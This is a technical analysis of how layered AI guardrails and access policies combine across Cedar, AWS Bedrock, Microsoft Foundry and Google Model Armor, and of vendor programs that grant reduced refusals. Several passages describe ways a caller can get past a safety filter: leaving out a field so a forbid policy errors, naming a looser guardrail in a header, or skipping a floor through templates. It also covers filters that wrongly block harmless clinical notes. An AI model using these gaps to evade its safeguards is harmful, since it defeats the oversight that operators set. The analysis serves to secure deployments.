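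Cutler and colleagues proved this property with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their theorem covers any forbid policy that "evaluates to true", which excludes a policy that runs into an error. According to Cedar's security guide, the engine ignores a policy with an error. This is the only error mode, according to a comment in Cedar's source code, though the developers debated others.

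Two policies adapted from the blog One Cloud Please show the danger of skipping policies that fail. One permits everything, and the other forbids any request unless a field called "viaAdminNetwork" is true. If the application leaves out the field, a case the forbid policy's author probably overlooked, evaluating that policy causes an error. Cedar then skips it and allows the request under the permit policy.

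The author can fix this by making the policy test whether the field exists before reading it, so that a missing field counts as "not on the admin network" and the engine refuses the request. Cedar's validator can find the mistake in advance by comparing policies with a schema, a description of the data that requests should contain. This works only if real requests match the schema. The application can also refuse any request for which Cedar reports an error, even if the decision was to allow it.

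Skipping a broken policy prevents one mistake from bringing down a whole application. If the policy was a permit, skipping it is also the cautious choice, because it can only reduce access. Skipping seems like the wrong choice for a forbid policy that sets a minimum safety requirement, because a missing safety rule can go unnoticed for months, while people notice an outage. XACML 3.0 handles this case more carefully, since a broken Deny policy turns a Permit into an Indeterminate.

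### Enforced links in Windows Group Policy

Companies use Windows Group Policy to configure their computers centrally. According to Microsoft's *Group Policy Processing*, Windows first applies the settings on the computer itself, then those for the site, then those for the domain (the company's network or a large part of it), and finally those for organisational units, which can be nested like departments and teams. When settings conflict, the later one overwrites the earlier one by default, so the innermost organisational unit takes priority.

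Administrators can block inheritance on an organisational unit, which stops ordinary settings from higher levels from applying there. They can also mark the link that attaches a policy to a site, domain or unit as "enforced", which prevents lower levels from overriding or blocking the policy. If several enforced links conflict, the one highest in the hierarchy prevails, which reverses the usual order.

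If hosts treated self-harm thresholds this way, the psychiatry project's threshold of 3 would override the group's threshold of 2 by default. If the group enforced its link, its threshold of 2 would apply even if the project had blocked inheritance.

An enforced setting imposes an exact value, so it can loosen a stricter local setting. Suppose a group enforces a threshold of 2 and a children's ward wants 1, which is stricter. The ward gets 2, whereas a "most restrictive wins" rule would give it 1. A designer who copies the "enforced" switch into an AI system needs to decide whether it should fix a value or set a minimum strictness.

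Replacing values makes sense for Group Policy because replacement works for any kind of setting. Group Policy also handles things like printers and desktop backgrounds, which have no stricter or looser version, so a rule that takes the minimum could not choose between them.

Changes also take time to reach the computers. By default, Windows refreshes its policies every 90 minutes, plus a random delay of up to 30 minutes, so neighbouring computers may follow different rules for about two hours after an administrator enforces a link.

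### What makes a floor hold

A floor must survive anything a lower-level party adds. Let K(P) be the set of requests that the host blocks when the policies in P apply. The floor holds if, for every policy q that a lower-level party could add,

K(P) ⊆ K(P together with q)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right, so adding a lower-level policy must never remove a check. The condition compares blocked requests rather than filter names because a project that raises its self-harm threshold from 2 to 3 still has the filter but no longer blocks medium-severity content.

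Suppose a group sets a threshold to g and a project sets it to p. The floor requires the host to use a value no higher than g, whatever p is. The nearest-wins rule fails this requirement because the host uses 3 when g = 2 and p = 3. Using the smaller of g and p meets the requirement, as does always using g.

If the host ignored the project's policy, the children's ward couldn't tighten its own filter. The requirement f(g, p) ≤ p prevents this by ensuring that the host is never looser than the project asked. Together with f(g, p) ≤ g, it means that f(g, p) can't exceed the smaller of g and p. The minimum is therefore the loosest rule that meets both requirements, and any stricter rule would block content that neither party asked the host to block.

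IAM combines limits by intersection, so a request succeeds only if every limit allows it. The host therefore blocks everything that any limit excludes, and adding a limit can never reduce what is blocked.

| Rule | Can a new lower-level policy undo a higher-level restriction? |
|---|---|
| XACML deny-overrides | No |
| XACML permit-overrides | Yes, with a single Permit |
| XACML first-applicable | Yes, if it comes earlier in the list |
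| IAM organisation policy or explicit deny | No |
| IAM permissions boundary | Yes, with some resource-based policies |
| Cedar forbid | No |
| Group Policy, ordinary link | Yes |
| Group Policy, enforced link | No |

The "No" entries assume that the higher-level policy works and that the lower-level party can't detach it. A caller may be able to disable a Cedar rule by leaving out a field the rule depends on, even though it couldn't do so by writing a policy.

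A project can weaken a group's check without removing it, by adding a check that changes the text first. Suppose the group's self-harm filter alerts a nurse when a patient seems to be at risk, and a project adds a step that removes quoted speech from notes. If that step runs first, the filter doesn't receive the patient's words and the nurse gets no alert. The removal would do no harm if the filter were there only to keep such text from the model, since the removal would do that too. To keep the alert working, the host has to run the group's filter on the original text.

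### The costs of stacking checks

A "most restrictive wins" rule preserves a minimum level of protection, but it lets any party add caution and none reduce it. The drawbacks of that caution build up, and often no one is responsible for their combined effect.

Suppose three independent checks each block 1% of harmless requests by mistake. A harmless request passes all three with probability 0.99³, or about 97.03%, so together the checks block about 2.97%. A team that measures only its own check sees just the 1%. Mistaken blocks are more likely to affect agents, which call a model many times to finish one task. If an agent makes 20 harmless calls and each goes through all three checks, the chance of at least one mistaken block is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

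Real checks are rarely independent. If all three wrongly block the same requests, the combined false-block rate stays at 1%, but they probably also miss the same harmful requests. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss 0.1%, whereas three near-copies would still miss about 10%. A tenant gets the most protection for a given rate of false blocks by adding checks that work differently from those it already has.

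None of this applies when several parties set thresholds for the same filter, because the host can run the classifier once with the lowest threshold. The error rate is then that of the strictest setting. In the hospital example, one classifier is enough for both the group's policy and the project's policy. Running the filter separately for each party would waste time and, if its scores varied between runs, cause extra mistakes.

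Each check can also add delay. Microsoft estimates that guardrails add about 50 to 100 milliseconds per intervention point, a place where Foundry can scan a request, such as the user's input or the model's output. Scanning both would add 100 to 200 milliseconds, which most people would hardly notice. If an agent makes ten tool calls and Foundry scans both what goes to the tool and what comes back, the 20 extra scans add one to two seconds when they run one after another. Checks that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one.

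Administrators of access-control systems rarely have to think about the delay that each new rule adds. AWS reports that applications using Cedar typically get a decision in less than a millisecond, even with hundreds of policies. A security team used to adding rules freely could make an AI application noticeably slow by adding only a handful of classifiers.

### Settings that cannot be ranked

Taking the minimum works for thresholds because one of any two different thresholds is stricter, but some settings can't be ranked this way. Suppose the hospital's security team requires programs to keep a log of every prompt for 90 days so that it can investigate misuse, and the psychiatry project forbids any storage of prompts because they contain patients' notes. Both rules protect someone, and neither is a stricter version of the other, so "strictest wins" can't resolve the conflict.

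It helps to write each policy as the set of values it allows. If security wants at least 90 days and psychiatry accepts at most 180, any period from 90 to 180 days satisfies both. If psychiatry accepts only zero days, no algorithm can find a period that satisfies both, so a person has to decide.

Under nearest wins, the project's ban on storage would prevail, but only because of the project's place in the hierarchy. A rule that favored the farthest level would be just as arbitrary and give the opposite result. XACML's deny-overrides doesn't help either. If both policies permit the request, but one requires the prompt to be kept and the other requires it to be deleted, both obligations match the final decision, so the system that enforces the decision receives both.

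Sometimes the parties can avoid the conflict by making the setting more precise. The hospital could store the time, the program's name and the category of any block for 90 days, and delete the text immediately. Security would lose some evidence but could still see which program was producing an unusual number of blocks. It is much easier to find this kind of compromise while writing the policies than while a request is waiting for an answer, which is a good reason to look for conflicts in advance.

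Other settings have the same problem. One policy may require a blocked user to see a helpline number, and another may require a neutral message that reveals nothing about the filter. Two policies may require processing in different countries.

Thresholds from different classifiers can't be ranked by strictness. For example, 0.2 on one of Amazon's scales is a smaller number than 2 on Microsoft's severity scale, but that doesn't make it stricter. Each classifier may block some requests that the other allows. If a tenant wants the protection of both, the host or gateway has to run both.

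A scale's name doesn't always make clear what the scale measures. AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* describes a content filter that returns a "severityScore" from 0.0 to 1.0, with higher numbers for stronger matches to the category. A stronger match could mean more serious content or a more confident classifier, and a tenant would have to test examples to find out how each affects the score.

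### Exact attributes and uncertain judgments

IAM and Cedar base their decisions on facts such as who sent a request, the requested action and the resource involved. A program either has a given role or doesn't. A safety classifier interprets the meaning of text, and it can be wrong even when every setting is correct.

AWS has connected the two kinds of decision in AgentCore, its service for running AI agents. Access policies there can now use the results of guardrails, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). Customers write these policies in Dogwood, a language that accepts every valid Cedar policy and adds new kinds of conditions. Plain Cedar can't express a condition on a guardrail's score or on what happened earlier in a session, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern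 Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes the ability to look back at an agent's earlier actions as the main difference from Cedar. Even with the new conditions, a forbid policy still overrides a permit.

The same text can get different decisions when an exact rule depends on an uncertain score. In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies to block*, Jinno (2026), a consultant, tested a policy that forbids a request if its violence score is above 0.2, the default threshold. The system blocked a short English death threat every time, but it blocked a Japanese threat to beat someone up in only three of four attempts. Jinno thought the score was probably moving around the threshold. Four attempts are far too few to estimate an error rate. Cutler and colleagues proved that Cedar always gives the same decision for the same request, data and policies,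 but the score is part of the data, so the decision can change when the score does.

The test also shows that default deny works differently for content than for access to files. AgentCore refuses any request that no policy permits, so Jinno had to add a policy permitting all requests to let harmless ones through. This is hard to avoid, because nobody can list every acceptable prompt in advance the way an administrator can list the people who may open a file. But once a policy permits everything, default deny has no effect, and only the forbid policies can block harmful requests.

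That makes skipping broken policies, as Cedar does, especially risky for content checks. AgentCore seems to behave differently. When Jinno used one guardrail policy for two models, one on Bedrock and one on Microsoft's Azure, AgentCore couldn't evaluate the policy for the Azure model and refused every request to it, including harmless ones. Jinno found the problem immediately and solved it by writing a separate policy for each model.

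When IAM denies a request, the request does break the written policy, so the denial is wrong only if the policy is. A safety classifier can also misjudge the request, so it may wrongly block a psychiatrist's notes even when the policy is sensible. Such mistakes can outnumber correct blocks when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones out of every 100,000. About eleven in twelve blocks are then mistakes, even though the classifier is right about 99% of the time.

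Administrators therefore need to test a threshold on real traffic in a way that an exact rule doesn't require. In AgentCore's log-only mode, a team can compare how many harmful requests each threshold would miss with how many harmless ones it would block. The results apply only to the traffic tested, so a threshold that works for the hospital's billing questions may be a poor choice for its psychiatric notes.

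## How Amazon, Microsoft and Google combine guardrails

The psychiatry program's request specifies a looser policy than the hospital group's. On Amazon Bedrock, the group's policy prevails if the group has imposed it centrally. On Microsoft Foundry, the policy specified in the request prevails. On Google's cloud, the outcome can depend on whether somebody saved the looser policy before or after the group set its minimum.

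### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock runs the guardrails set for the organisation, the account and the request together, and the strictest control applies. It has done so since central enforcement became generally available in April 2026.

Different people control each level. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*, only the organisation's management account, or an account it has delegated this to, can manage the policies that impose a guardrail on other accounts. An account's administrator can impose another guardrail on everything in that account, and a caller can name one more in the request. AWS suggests using the organisation's guardrail as a baseline, the account's for a department's needs and the request's for a particular application.

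When two guardrails set the same filter to different strengths, the "strictest" is clearly the stronger setting. AWS's tutorial doesn't explain how it ranks guardrails that take different actions. If the group's guardrail masks patients' names and a project's guardrail blocks any text that contains one, blocking presumably prevails. The project would then get refusals where the group had only wanted masking.

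Central enforcement covers only the AWS regions (separate groups of data centres) that the policy lists, and the group has to create a guardrail in each one. If the policy lists Frankfurt but not Ireland, calls to a model in Ireland run without the organisation's guardrail. The group can prevent this with an organisation policy that denies Bedrock calls in regions that central enforcement doesn't cover.

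The policy can also list particular models to include or exclude. It covers every model by default, and AWS excludes any model that appears on both lists. Models that don't support guardrails, such as embedding models, need to be excluded. In the preview version, they returned an error if an enforced guardrail applied to them.

Automated reasoning checks, which test factual claims in a response against formal rules, don't work in an enforced guardrail. If an administrator includes them, calls fail. A hospital that wanted to check statements about drug doses this way would have to ask each application's developers to add the check.

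Enforcement applies only to model calls, so a tenant has to set up checks on an agent's tools separately, through policies in AWS's AgentCore.

### The earlier IAM rule

AWS's older method, the access policy that requires a particular guardrail, uses an IAM condition called bedrock:GuardrailIdentifier, which AWS introduced on March 18, 2025.

The rule requires an exact match, regardless of how strict the guardrail is. If the children's ward builds a guardrail that is stricter than the group's in every respect and names it in a request, AWS rejects the request because the identifier doesn't match. The administrator could add the ward's guardrail to the access policy, but would first have to compare the two guardrails by hand, and do so again for each new version the ward wanted. Under central enforcement, the ward can name its own guardrail, and it runs alongside the group's.

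The IAM condition is still useful for narrower requirements because an administrator can attach an access policy to a single role, whereas an enforced guardrail applies to a whole account. The group could enforce its general guardrail everywhere and use the condition to require the patient helpline's program to specify an additional guardrail.

### Whether a parent policy can forbid overrides

An AWS organisation is a tree with a root, organisational units below it and accounts at the ends of the branches. Administrators can attach Bedrock policies at any of these points. Before any request arrives, AWS merges the policies that affect an account into one, called the "effective policy".

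This merging uses inheritance operators, which are instructions for combining a policy with the ones above it, rather than a "most restrictive wins" rule. AWS's *Policy syntax and inheritance for declarative policy types* includes Bedrock policies among the types that use these operators. According to AWS's *Inheritance operators*, "@@assign" replaces an inherited value, "@@append" adds items to an inherited list and "@@remove" takes items off one. By default, a lower policy can use all three.

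If the root policy names the group's strict guardrail, a policy attached to the psychiatry account could use "@@assign" to replace it with a looser one. The account's effective policy would then contain only the looser guardrail, so AWS would combine that one, rather than the strict one, with any guardrail from the account or the request. A lower policy could also add a chat model to the list of excluded models, which would remove the organisation's guardrail from that model.

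A parent policy can forbid this by setting "@@operators_allowed_for_child_policies" to "@@none". Lower policies then can't change the values it defines or reverse the ban. The author has to write this line by hand because the console's visual editor offers only "@@assign". AWS's sample Bedrock policy doesn't include the line, so if a group copies the sample, lower policies can replace its values.

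The danger is limited because ordinary member accounts can't write these policies. The lock mainly protects against mistakes and disagreements among central administrators, which become more likely once the management account has delegated the job. Leaving the policy unlocked also has a legitimate use, since the group could then give psychiatry an exception by replacing the guardrail for that one account. AWS recommends checking the effective policy of a few representative accounts after every change, which should reveal an accidental replacement.

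### Microsoft Foundry

In Microsoft's Foundry, the guardrail setting closest to the request usually overrides the others. Each model deployment uses Microsoft's default guardrail unless somebody assigns another. If a caller names a guardrail in the x-policy-id header, Microsoft applies that one to the call instead of the deployment's.

Microsoft's documentation describes the header as an override and doesn't mention merging the two guardrails. The psychiatry project's developers may want to change only the self-harm threshold, but their guardrail has to include everything else the group requires. If they forget to copy the check for personal information, they lose redaction along with the stricter threshold.

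The header doesn't work for chats that include images. Microsoft uses the default guardrail for those chats. The assistant could summarise a psychiatrist's typed note but block a scan of the same note.

Microsoft sets its own minimum, because customers can't turn off the four main harm filters without its approval. Even the loosest guardrail an ordinary tenant can create should therefore block high-severity self-harm content, whichever guardrail the header names. The tenant can't raise this minimum for its callers by assigning a stricter guardrail to the deployment, because the header overrides that guardrail.

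Microsoft's guardrails can apply to an agent as well as to a model. The agent guardrails were still in preview in June 2026, and they cover only agents built in Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service. An agent inherits its model's guardrail unless someone assigns one to the agent itself, which Microsoft says "fully overrides" the model's.

Microsoft illustrates this with a violence filter. The model's guardrail has a high threshold for input and output. The agent's guardrail has a low threshold for both, and no violence control for tools. Foundry then scans the user's question and the final answer at the low threshold, which blocks more. It doesn't scan what the agent sends to a tool or what the tool returns. The override makes the filter stricter here, but would make the filter looser if the two thresholds were swapped.

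The gap around tools could matter a lot to the hospital. If an agent fetches psychiatric notes from a records database, even a strict self-harm filter on user input wouldn't scan them when they arrive, because they are a tool's response. The filter could still block the final summary. To check the notes themselves, somebody would have to add a self-harm control for tool responses to the agent's guardrail.

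An agent and a model with the same guardrail may not get the same checks. Foundry can check whether the documents given to a model support its answer, but in June 2026 it skipped this check when the guardrail belonged to an agent.

### Whether Azure's minimum binds the header

A tenant can set minimum controls for many deployments at once through Azure Policy, Microsoft's system for applying rules to cloud resources. Creating such a policy requires the Owner or Resource Policy Contributor role for an Azure subscription or for a resource group, a set of resources within a subscription. The policy's author can exempt individual deployments or, if the policy covers a subscription, whole resource groups.

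Microsoft says tenants can use these policies to "mandate" minimum controls, but in the process it describes, a deployment that falls short seems to keep running until a person changes it. Azure Policy scans the deployments, and Foundry marks those that fail with "Violations detected". Someone can then select "Fix now", which opens the deployment's guardrail settings. A new policy can take up to 30 minutes to appear in Foundry, and the results arrive only after a scan.

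Microsoft's instructions for guardrail policies don't mention the x-policy-id header, and its description of the header doesn't mention minimums, so it is unclear whether the header can take a request below the minimum.

Microsoft's wording suggests that a request header can override the minimum controls. Microsoft defines these controls as the minimum for a deployment to count as compliant. A header changes only one request, not the deployment's settings, so a scan would still find the deployment compliant.

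Foundry's guardrails are Azure resources, so Azure Policy could in principle reject a guardrail that was too loose before any caller could name it. Microsoft offers rules for its AI services that can deny a configuration, including one that restricts which externally created models a tenant may deploy. But its instructions for guardrail policies describe comparing the settings of deployments, and don't cover rejecting a loose guardrail that no deployment uses.

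The hospital's security team should assume that the header can override the minimum until a test shows otherwise. To test this, the team could leave the group's guardrail on a test deployment, name the psychiatry guardrail in the header and send text that the filter is known to rate as medium severity. If the model answers, the header has overridden the minimum. The team could also keep the psychiatry guardrail in a separate Azure resource with its own keys, which should prevent the billing program from naming it.

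Microsoft's advice to "start restrictive, then relax" could also mislead whoever sets the minimum. Microsoft recommends beginning with higher thresholds and moving down, which repeats the mix-up in the threshold labels. An administrator who followed this literally would start with the loosest setting.

### Google Model Armor

In Google's Model Armor, a template is a saved set of filters, and floor settings are meant to be the minimum for templates and traffic. Administrators can define floor settings for an organisation, a folder of projects or a single project. When these settings conflict, Google applies the ones lowest in the hierarchy, so a project's floor settings override those of its folder.

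A project can inherit the floor settings above it, replace them with its own or disable them. According to Google's page in August 2026, disabling them means that no detection rules apply to the project's templates or its Gemini traffic. A higher-level floor setting is therefore only a default, as defined here, for anyone who can change the project's settings.

In an example from Google, a folder requires a filter for malicious links, and a project inside it requires detection of prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text to manipulate the model. A template could easily meet both requirements, but Google says only that the project's templates must include prompt injection detection, because project settings take precedence. Google also says that a project's custom settings override "any inherited floor settings", so the project probably loses the requirement for the link filter.

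The group can keep control by deciding who may edit the settings. A project's developers can't disable the floor without the permissions in the floor administrator role. Google warns that other roles may include the same permissions, so the security team has to check those too.

Floor settings can also screen live requests to Gemini models, but only if someone turns this on in each project, by hand or with a script. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the command that turns on screening sets it to inspect-only mode, so the floor blocks nothing until someone changes the mode.

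A caller can name one template for the prompt and another for the response. Google also offers built-in safety filters for Gemini, and its documentation sets out what happens for each combination:

| Request names a template? | Built-in filters configured? | Floor settings active? | What runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | Nothing, because Google returns an error |
| Yes | No | Either | The template only |
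| No | Yes | Yes | The floor settings and the built-in filters, with the stricter outcome |
| No | No | Yes | The floor settings only |
| No | Yes | No | The built-in filters only |
| No | No | No | Neither |

Two precedence rules can therefore apply to the same request. Floor settings and built-in filters combine under "most restrictive wins", but a template replaces the floor settings under "nearest wins".

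A list on the same page contradicts the third row. In that list, the built-in filters have the lowest precedence and apply only if the tenant has defined neither a template nor floor settings. The table is more specific, so it is probably right, but a tenant that relies on both sets of filters should test them together.

### What template conformance repairs

When a request names a template, that template runs instead of the floor, so a caller could avoid the floor by naming a very loose template. Google tries to prevent this with a conformance rule, which blocks saving a new or updated template that is less strict than the floor. A request that names a template saved under this rule gets filters at least as strict as that floor's.

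On Bedrock, by contrast, a developer can name a looser guardrail and learn of the conflict only when the stricter one blocks a request.

When a group introduces or tightens its floor, Google reports a violation for any existing template that is looser, but doesn't say that it changes or disables the template. A caller who names that template still gets the looser filters. Whoever next edits the template will have to make it conform, but a template that works well may go years without an edit.

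Google sends the report, called a finding, through its Security Command Center, but only to customers on the Premium or Enterprise tier. Other customers would have to look for old templates themselves. After any change to the floor, an administrator should review the existing templates and update or delete those that don't meet the new minimum.

Google notes that the conformance check also doesn't cover Sensitive Data Protection, the service that finds personal information. Even if the hospital group's floor required a patient-data check, a developer could apparently still save a template without one. A request naming that template would skip the check, because the template replaces the floor.

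It is also unclear whether the conformance check covers inspect-only mode, which templates can use too. Google says a template can't be less strict than the floor, but the violations it lists concern missing filters and confidence levels. A template with all the required filters in inspect-only mode might therefore pass the check and replace a floor that blocks. The security team can find out by trying to save such a template.

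Conformance can't help if the project has loosened its own floor settings, since templates then have to meet only the looser standard. Custom organisation policies may help. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, tenants have been able to use them since October 21, 2026 to require certain filters in templates. These policies are separate from floor settings, so a project that disables its floor may still have to obey them. However, they apply only to new or updated templates, so they don't cover old templates until those are updated.

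### The hospital request on all three hosts

The three hosts grade content on different scales, so suppose that on each host the group's policy would block the psychiatrist's notes and the project's policy would allow them. Suppose also that the project's developers forgot to include the patient-data check. The request contains the notes as ordinary text and names the project's policy.

| Arrangement | Self-harm check | Patient-data check |
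|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, with the group's guardrail enforced across the organisation | Blocks the notes | Runs |
| Bedrock, with an IAM rule requiring the group's guardrail | AWS rejects the call for naming the wrong guardrail | The call never reaches the model |
| Foundry, with the group's guardrail on the deployment | Allows the notes | Doesn't run |
| Foundry, with a guardrail policy that also sets a minimum | Probably allows the notes, but the documentation doesn't settle it | Probably doesn't run |
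| Model Armor, with a project template older than the floor | Allows the notes | Doesn't run |
| Model Armor, with a floor older than the project's template | Google refuses to save the template, so the program can't name it | The floor's check runs if the program names no template |

The Model Armor rows are for a project that uses the group's floor and has set it to block. In the last row, the program has to resend its request without the template, and the floor then blocks the notes.

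The right-hand column may worry the security team more than the middle one. The psychiatrists have a good reason to want a looser self-harm filter, but nobody decided to stop protecting patient data. Foundry and Model Armor drop the patient-data check because they replace one whole policy with another. If they replaced only the settings the project had changed, the project could have its looser self-harm threshold and the group would keep its patient-data check.

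The group's redaction rule creates another problem on Google's cloud. Sensitive Data Protection can mask personal details, but Model Armor doesn't pass the masked text back to the Gemini service. In blocking mode, it blocks the whole text. Since most clinical notes contain patient data, blocking them would make the assistant nearly useless to psychiatrists. The hospital would have to mask the notes in its own program before sending them.

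### Uniform protection

AWS argues that central enforcement frees a security team from checking every account's configuration. This is a strong argument for a large organisation, because one guardrail per region is much easier to inspect than dozens written by different teams.

The drawback of a central policy is that a mistake in it affects every account it covers. An incorrect guardrail identifier, for example, makes all Bedrock calls in those accounts fail, so AWS recommends attaching a new policy to a few accounts first. The enforced guardrail's checks also count against each member account's usage quotas, even though the projects didn't choose them.

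A uniform threshold can also be wrong for some of the work it covers. In a Microsoft Q&A (2025) thread about clinical documentation, a Microsoft moderator acknowledged that the self-harm filter could treat phrases such as "suicidal thoughts denied" as unsafe, though in a clinical note this means the patient reported no such thoughts. One support thread can't show how often this happens, but even a modest error rate would disrupt psychiatrists' work.

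### Flexibility for each application

Microsoft's header lets several applications share one deployment while using different guardrails, so the hospital wouldn't need a separate deployment for each department. A team could also use the header to try a new guardrail on a few test requests. Assigning that guardrail to the deployment would immediately change the checks for every caller that relies on the deployment's assigned guardrail.

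If the header could only add checks, the billing program could still request stricter filtering, and a team could still test a stricter guardrail safely. But psychiatry needs a looser filter, which such a header couldn't provide. The problem with Microsoft's design is that every program that can use the deployment and name the guardrail can get the looser filter too, whether or not it has psychiatry's reasons.

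Agents need their own guardrails because a model's guardrail can't scan tool calls or tool responses. Microsoft replaces the model's guardrail with the agent's, but it could run both, as AWS does with its guardrails, and still cover the tools. Running both would add some delay and stop an agent's developer from loosening a filter that is too strict for the agent's job.

### Local knowledge

Google's rule that lower-level settings take precedence makes most sense if the people closest to the work know best which checks it needs. When a central team's filter blocks a harmless note from a psychiatry project, the project's staff find out the same day and can recognise the error. The central team may see only a slightly higher number of blocks.

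Psychiatrists know which descriptions of self-harm are routine in their notes, but they probably know no more than the central team about malicious links or prompt injection. When a project disables its floor settings, it drops the requirements for all three.

In Bedrock, the central team can change the checks for one project if it is willing to act on what that project's staff know. It can attach a different policy to the psychiatry project's account, with a looser self-harm filter and the same patient-data check. This works well only if the project has its own account. If it shares one with the billing program, the looser filter applies to both.

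## Permission to run with fewer checks

To get a looser filter, the psychiatry project can ask the hospital's security team for an entitlement, which is a permission to run with fewer or looser checks, instead of relying on a gap in the host's rules. A higher party grants an entitlement in advance, to a named holder and for a limited scope, and can withdraw it.

Under the test for opt-outs, a party with a working entitlement has an opt-out, since it can send a request that skips the check. An opt-out is an entitlement only if a higher party chose to grant it. On Microsoft Foundry, the billing program can opt out of the group's filter by naming psychiatry's policy, but it has no entitlement, because nobody decided to allow this.

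A setting that every customer can change isn't an entitlement either. Any customer can set Microsoft's self-harm threshold to high, and Microsoft doesn't ask who they are or why.

### Judging the customer as well as the request

Vendors grant entitlements partly because the text of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer fixing a program or an attacker trying to break into one. A classifier that sees only the request can't tell which, so in February 2026 OpenAI began a pilot that also considers who the customer is.

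OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published in August, split this access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. It removes the system-level safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, including penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission.

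OpenAI tested the tiers on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards on and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference because the model's own training still led it to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for Red customers, completed 95.0%. The test reveals little about how much Blue helps with the everyday defensive work OpenAI designed it for.

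### From OpenAI's approval to a single request

As of November 2026, an organisation that wants what OpenAI calls "reduced refusals" through the API has to go through four steps. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes them:

1. The organisation fills in a form and verifies its business through Persona, an identity-checking company. OpenAI runs its own checks and decides whether the organisation is eligible for Blue, Red or both.
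2. An owner of the organisation's API account turns on the approved tier for a particular project. The controls start off. The project's own owner can't turn them on, and nobody can turn them on for the account's default project.
3. A developer sends requests with a key from that project and names a model that the approval covers.
4. A field in the request, access_programs.cyber, selects "standard", "daybreak_blue" or "daybreak_red".

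These steps combine by intersection, like the limits in AWS IAM. Let V be the set of requests for which OpenAI has approved reduced refusals, P the set that comes from enabled projects, and R the set that selects the tier. The requests that run with reduced refusals are

V ∩ P ∩ R

When an account owner enables another project, this enlarges P but not V, so the organisation can't exceed its approval. If a request needs access the project doesn't have, the API returns an error.

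The "standard" value also lets an entitled program keep the usual safeguards for requests that don't need the exception. Whether the other two values change anything depends on the model, as OpenAI sets out in its overview of the programme:

| Model | Not approved, or Daybreak off | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
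| Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval for the model |

A Blue customer who switches from GPT-6 Sol to the stronger Astra therefore gets the standard safeguards back. OpenAI says it is working to offer Blue customers reduced refusals on Astra too.

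### When the request omits the field

Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies the standard safeguards to any request that omits access_programs.cyber, even if the organisation has Red approval and the project is enabled. For earlier models, a request that omits the field gets the highest tier available to it.

OpenAI's *WebSocket events*, a reference page for programmers, details the older rule. Models in the Blue tier use Daybreak Blue if the project has access, and otherwise usually fall back to the standard safeguards. Models in the Red tier use Daybreak Red, or return an error if the project lacks access. A request to GPT-6 Sol from an enabled project can therefore run with reduced refusals even if its author didn't ask for them.

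Suppose the hospital's security staff have a project with Blue access for checking the hospital's own software. A colleague borrows the project's key for the patients' app and sends requests to GPT-6 Sol without the field. Patients then use a model that refuses fewer cyber requests, and nothing in the app's code shows it. OpenAI forbids using Daybreak in customer-facing products, but the requests still go through. Under the rule for Terra, the app would have kept the standard safeguards.

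OpenAI's wording, "starting with" Terra, suggests that later models will follow the same rule. For GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI requires Daybreak to be on for the request and refers developers to model-specific settings. A developer who fills in the field every time doesn't need to remember which models follow which rule.

Codex users make the same choice with a toggle in the app. Requests get standard safeguards until the user turns the toggle on. Earlier models keep their old behaviour in versions of Codex without the toggle.

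Requiring an explicit choice has a small drawback, because an approved customer may run into refusals and conclude that the approval hasn't worked. In its troubleshooting advice, OpenAI tells Red customers who still get refusals from Terra to check this setting. That confusion seems much easier to fix than an app that has run with fewer safeguards for months.

### Microsoft's modified content filters

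Microsoft explained in December 2025 that every tenant can set different severity thresholds for prompts and responses and turn off the jailbreak detector. A tenant needs approval to turn off a harm filter or set it only to annotate. Microsoft calls this entitlement "modified content filters" or, more recently, "modified guardrails".

In June 2026, Microsoft let customers and partners apply to run with fewer checks only if they had a Microsoft account team or belonged to an eligible programme. A tenant needs separate approval to change abuse monitoring, Microsoft's system for finding misuse.

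The psychiatry project wants to block only high-severity content, so it needs permission from the hospital but not from Microsoft. However, Microsoft rates descriptions of suicide methods as high severity, so the filter would block a note containing one at every threshold. The hospital's security team couldn't authorise an exception without Microsoft's approval. If Microsoft approved one, the hospital could set the filter to annotate only, so that the notes went through with a severity label and the security team could still count them.

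Microsoft's Copilot Chat has a similar arrangement inside the tenant. According to Microsoft, a user can turn off harmful content protection within a conversation, for example to summarise sensitive material, but only if an administrator has enabled the feature for that user.

### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, with different safeguards for different customers. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and Anthropic lifted some of its safeguards. Anthropic tuned Fable's safeguards cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

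The first Mythos 5 customers got access through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic runs with the US government. Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted defenders reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that this program would later include Mythos-class models.

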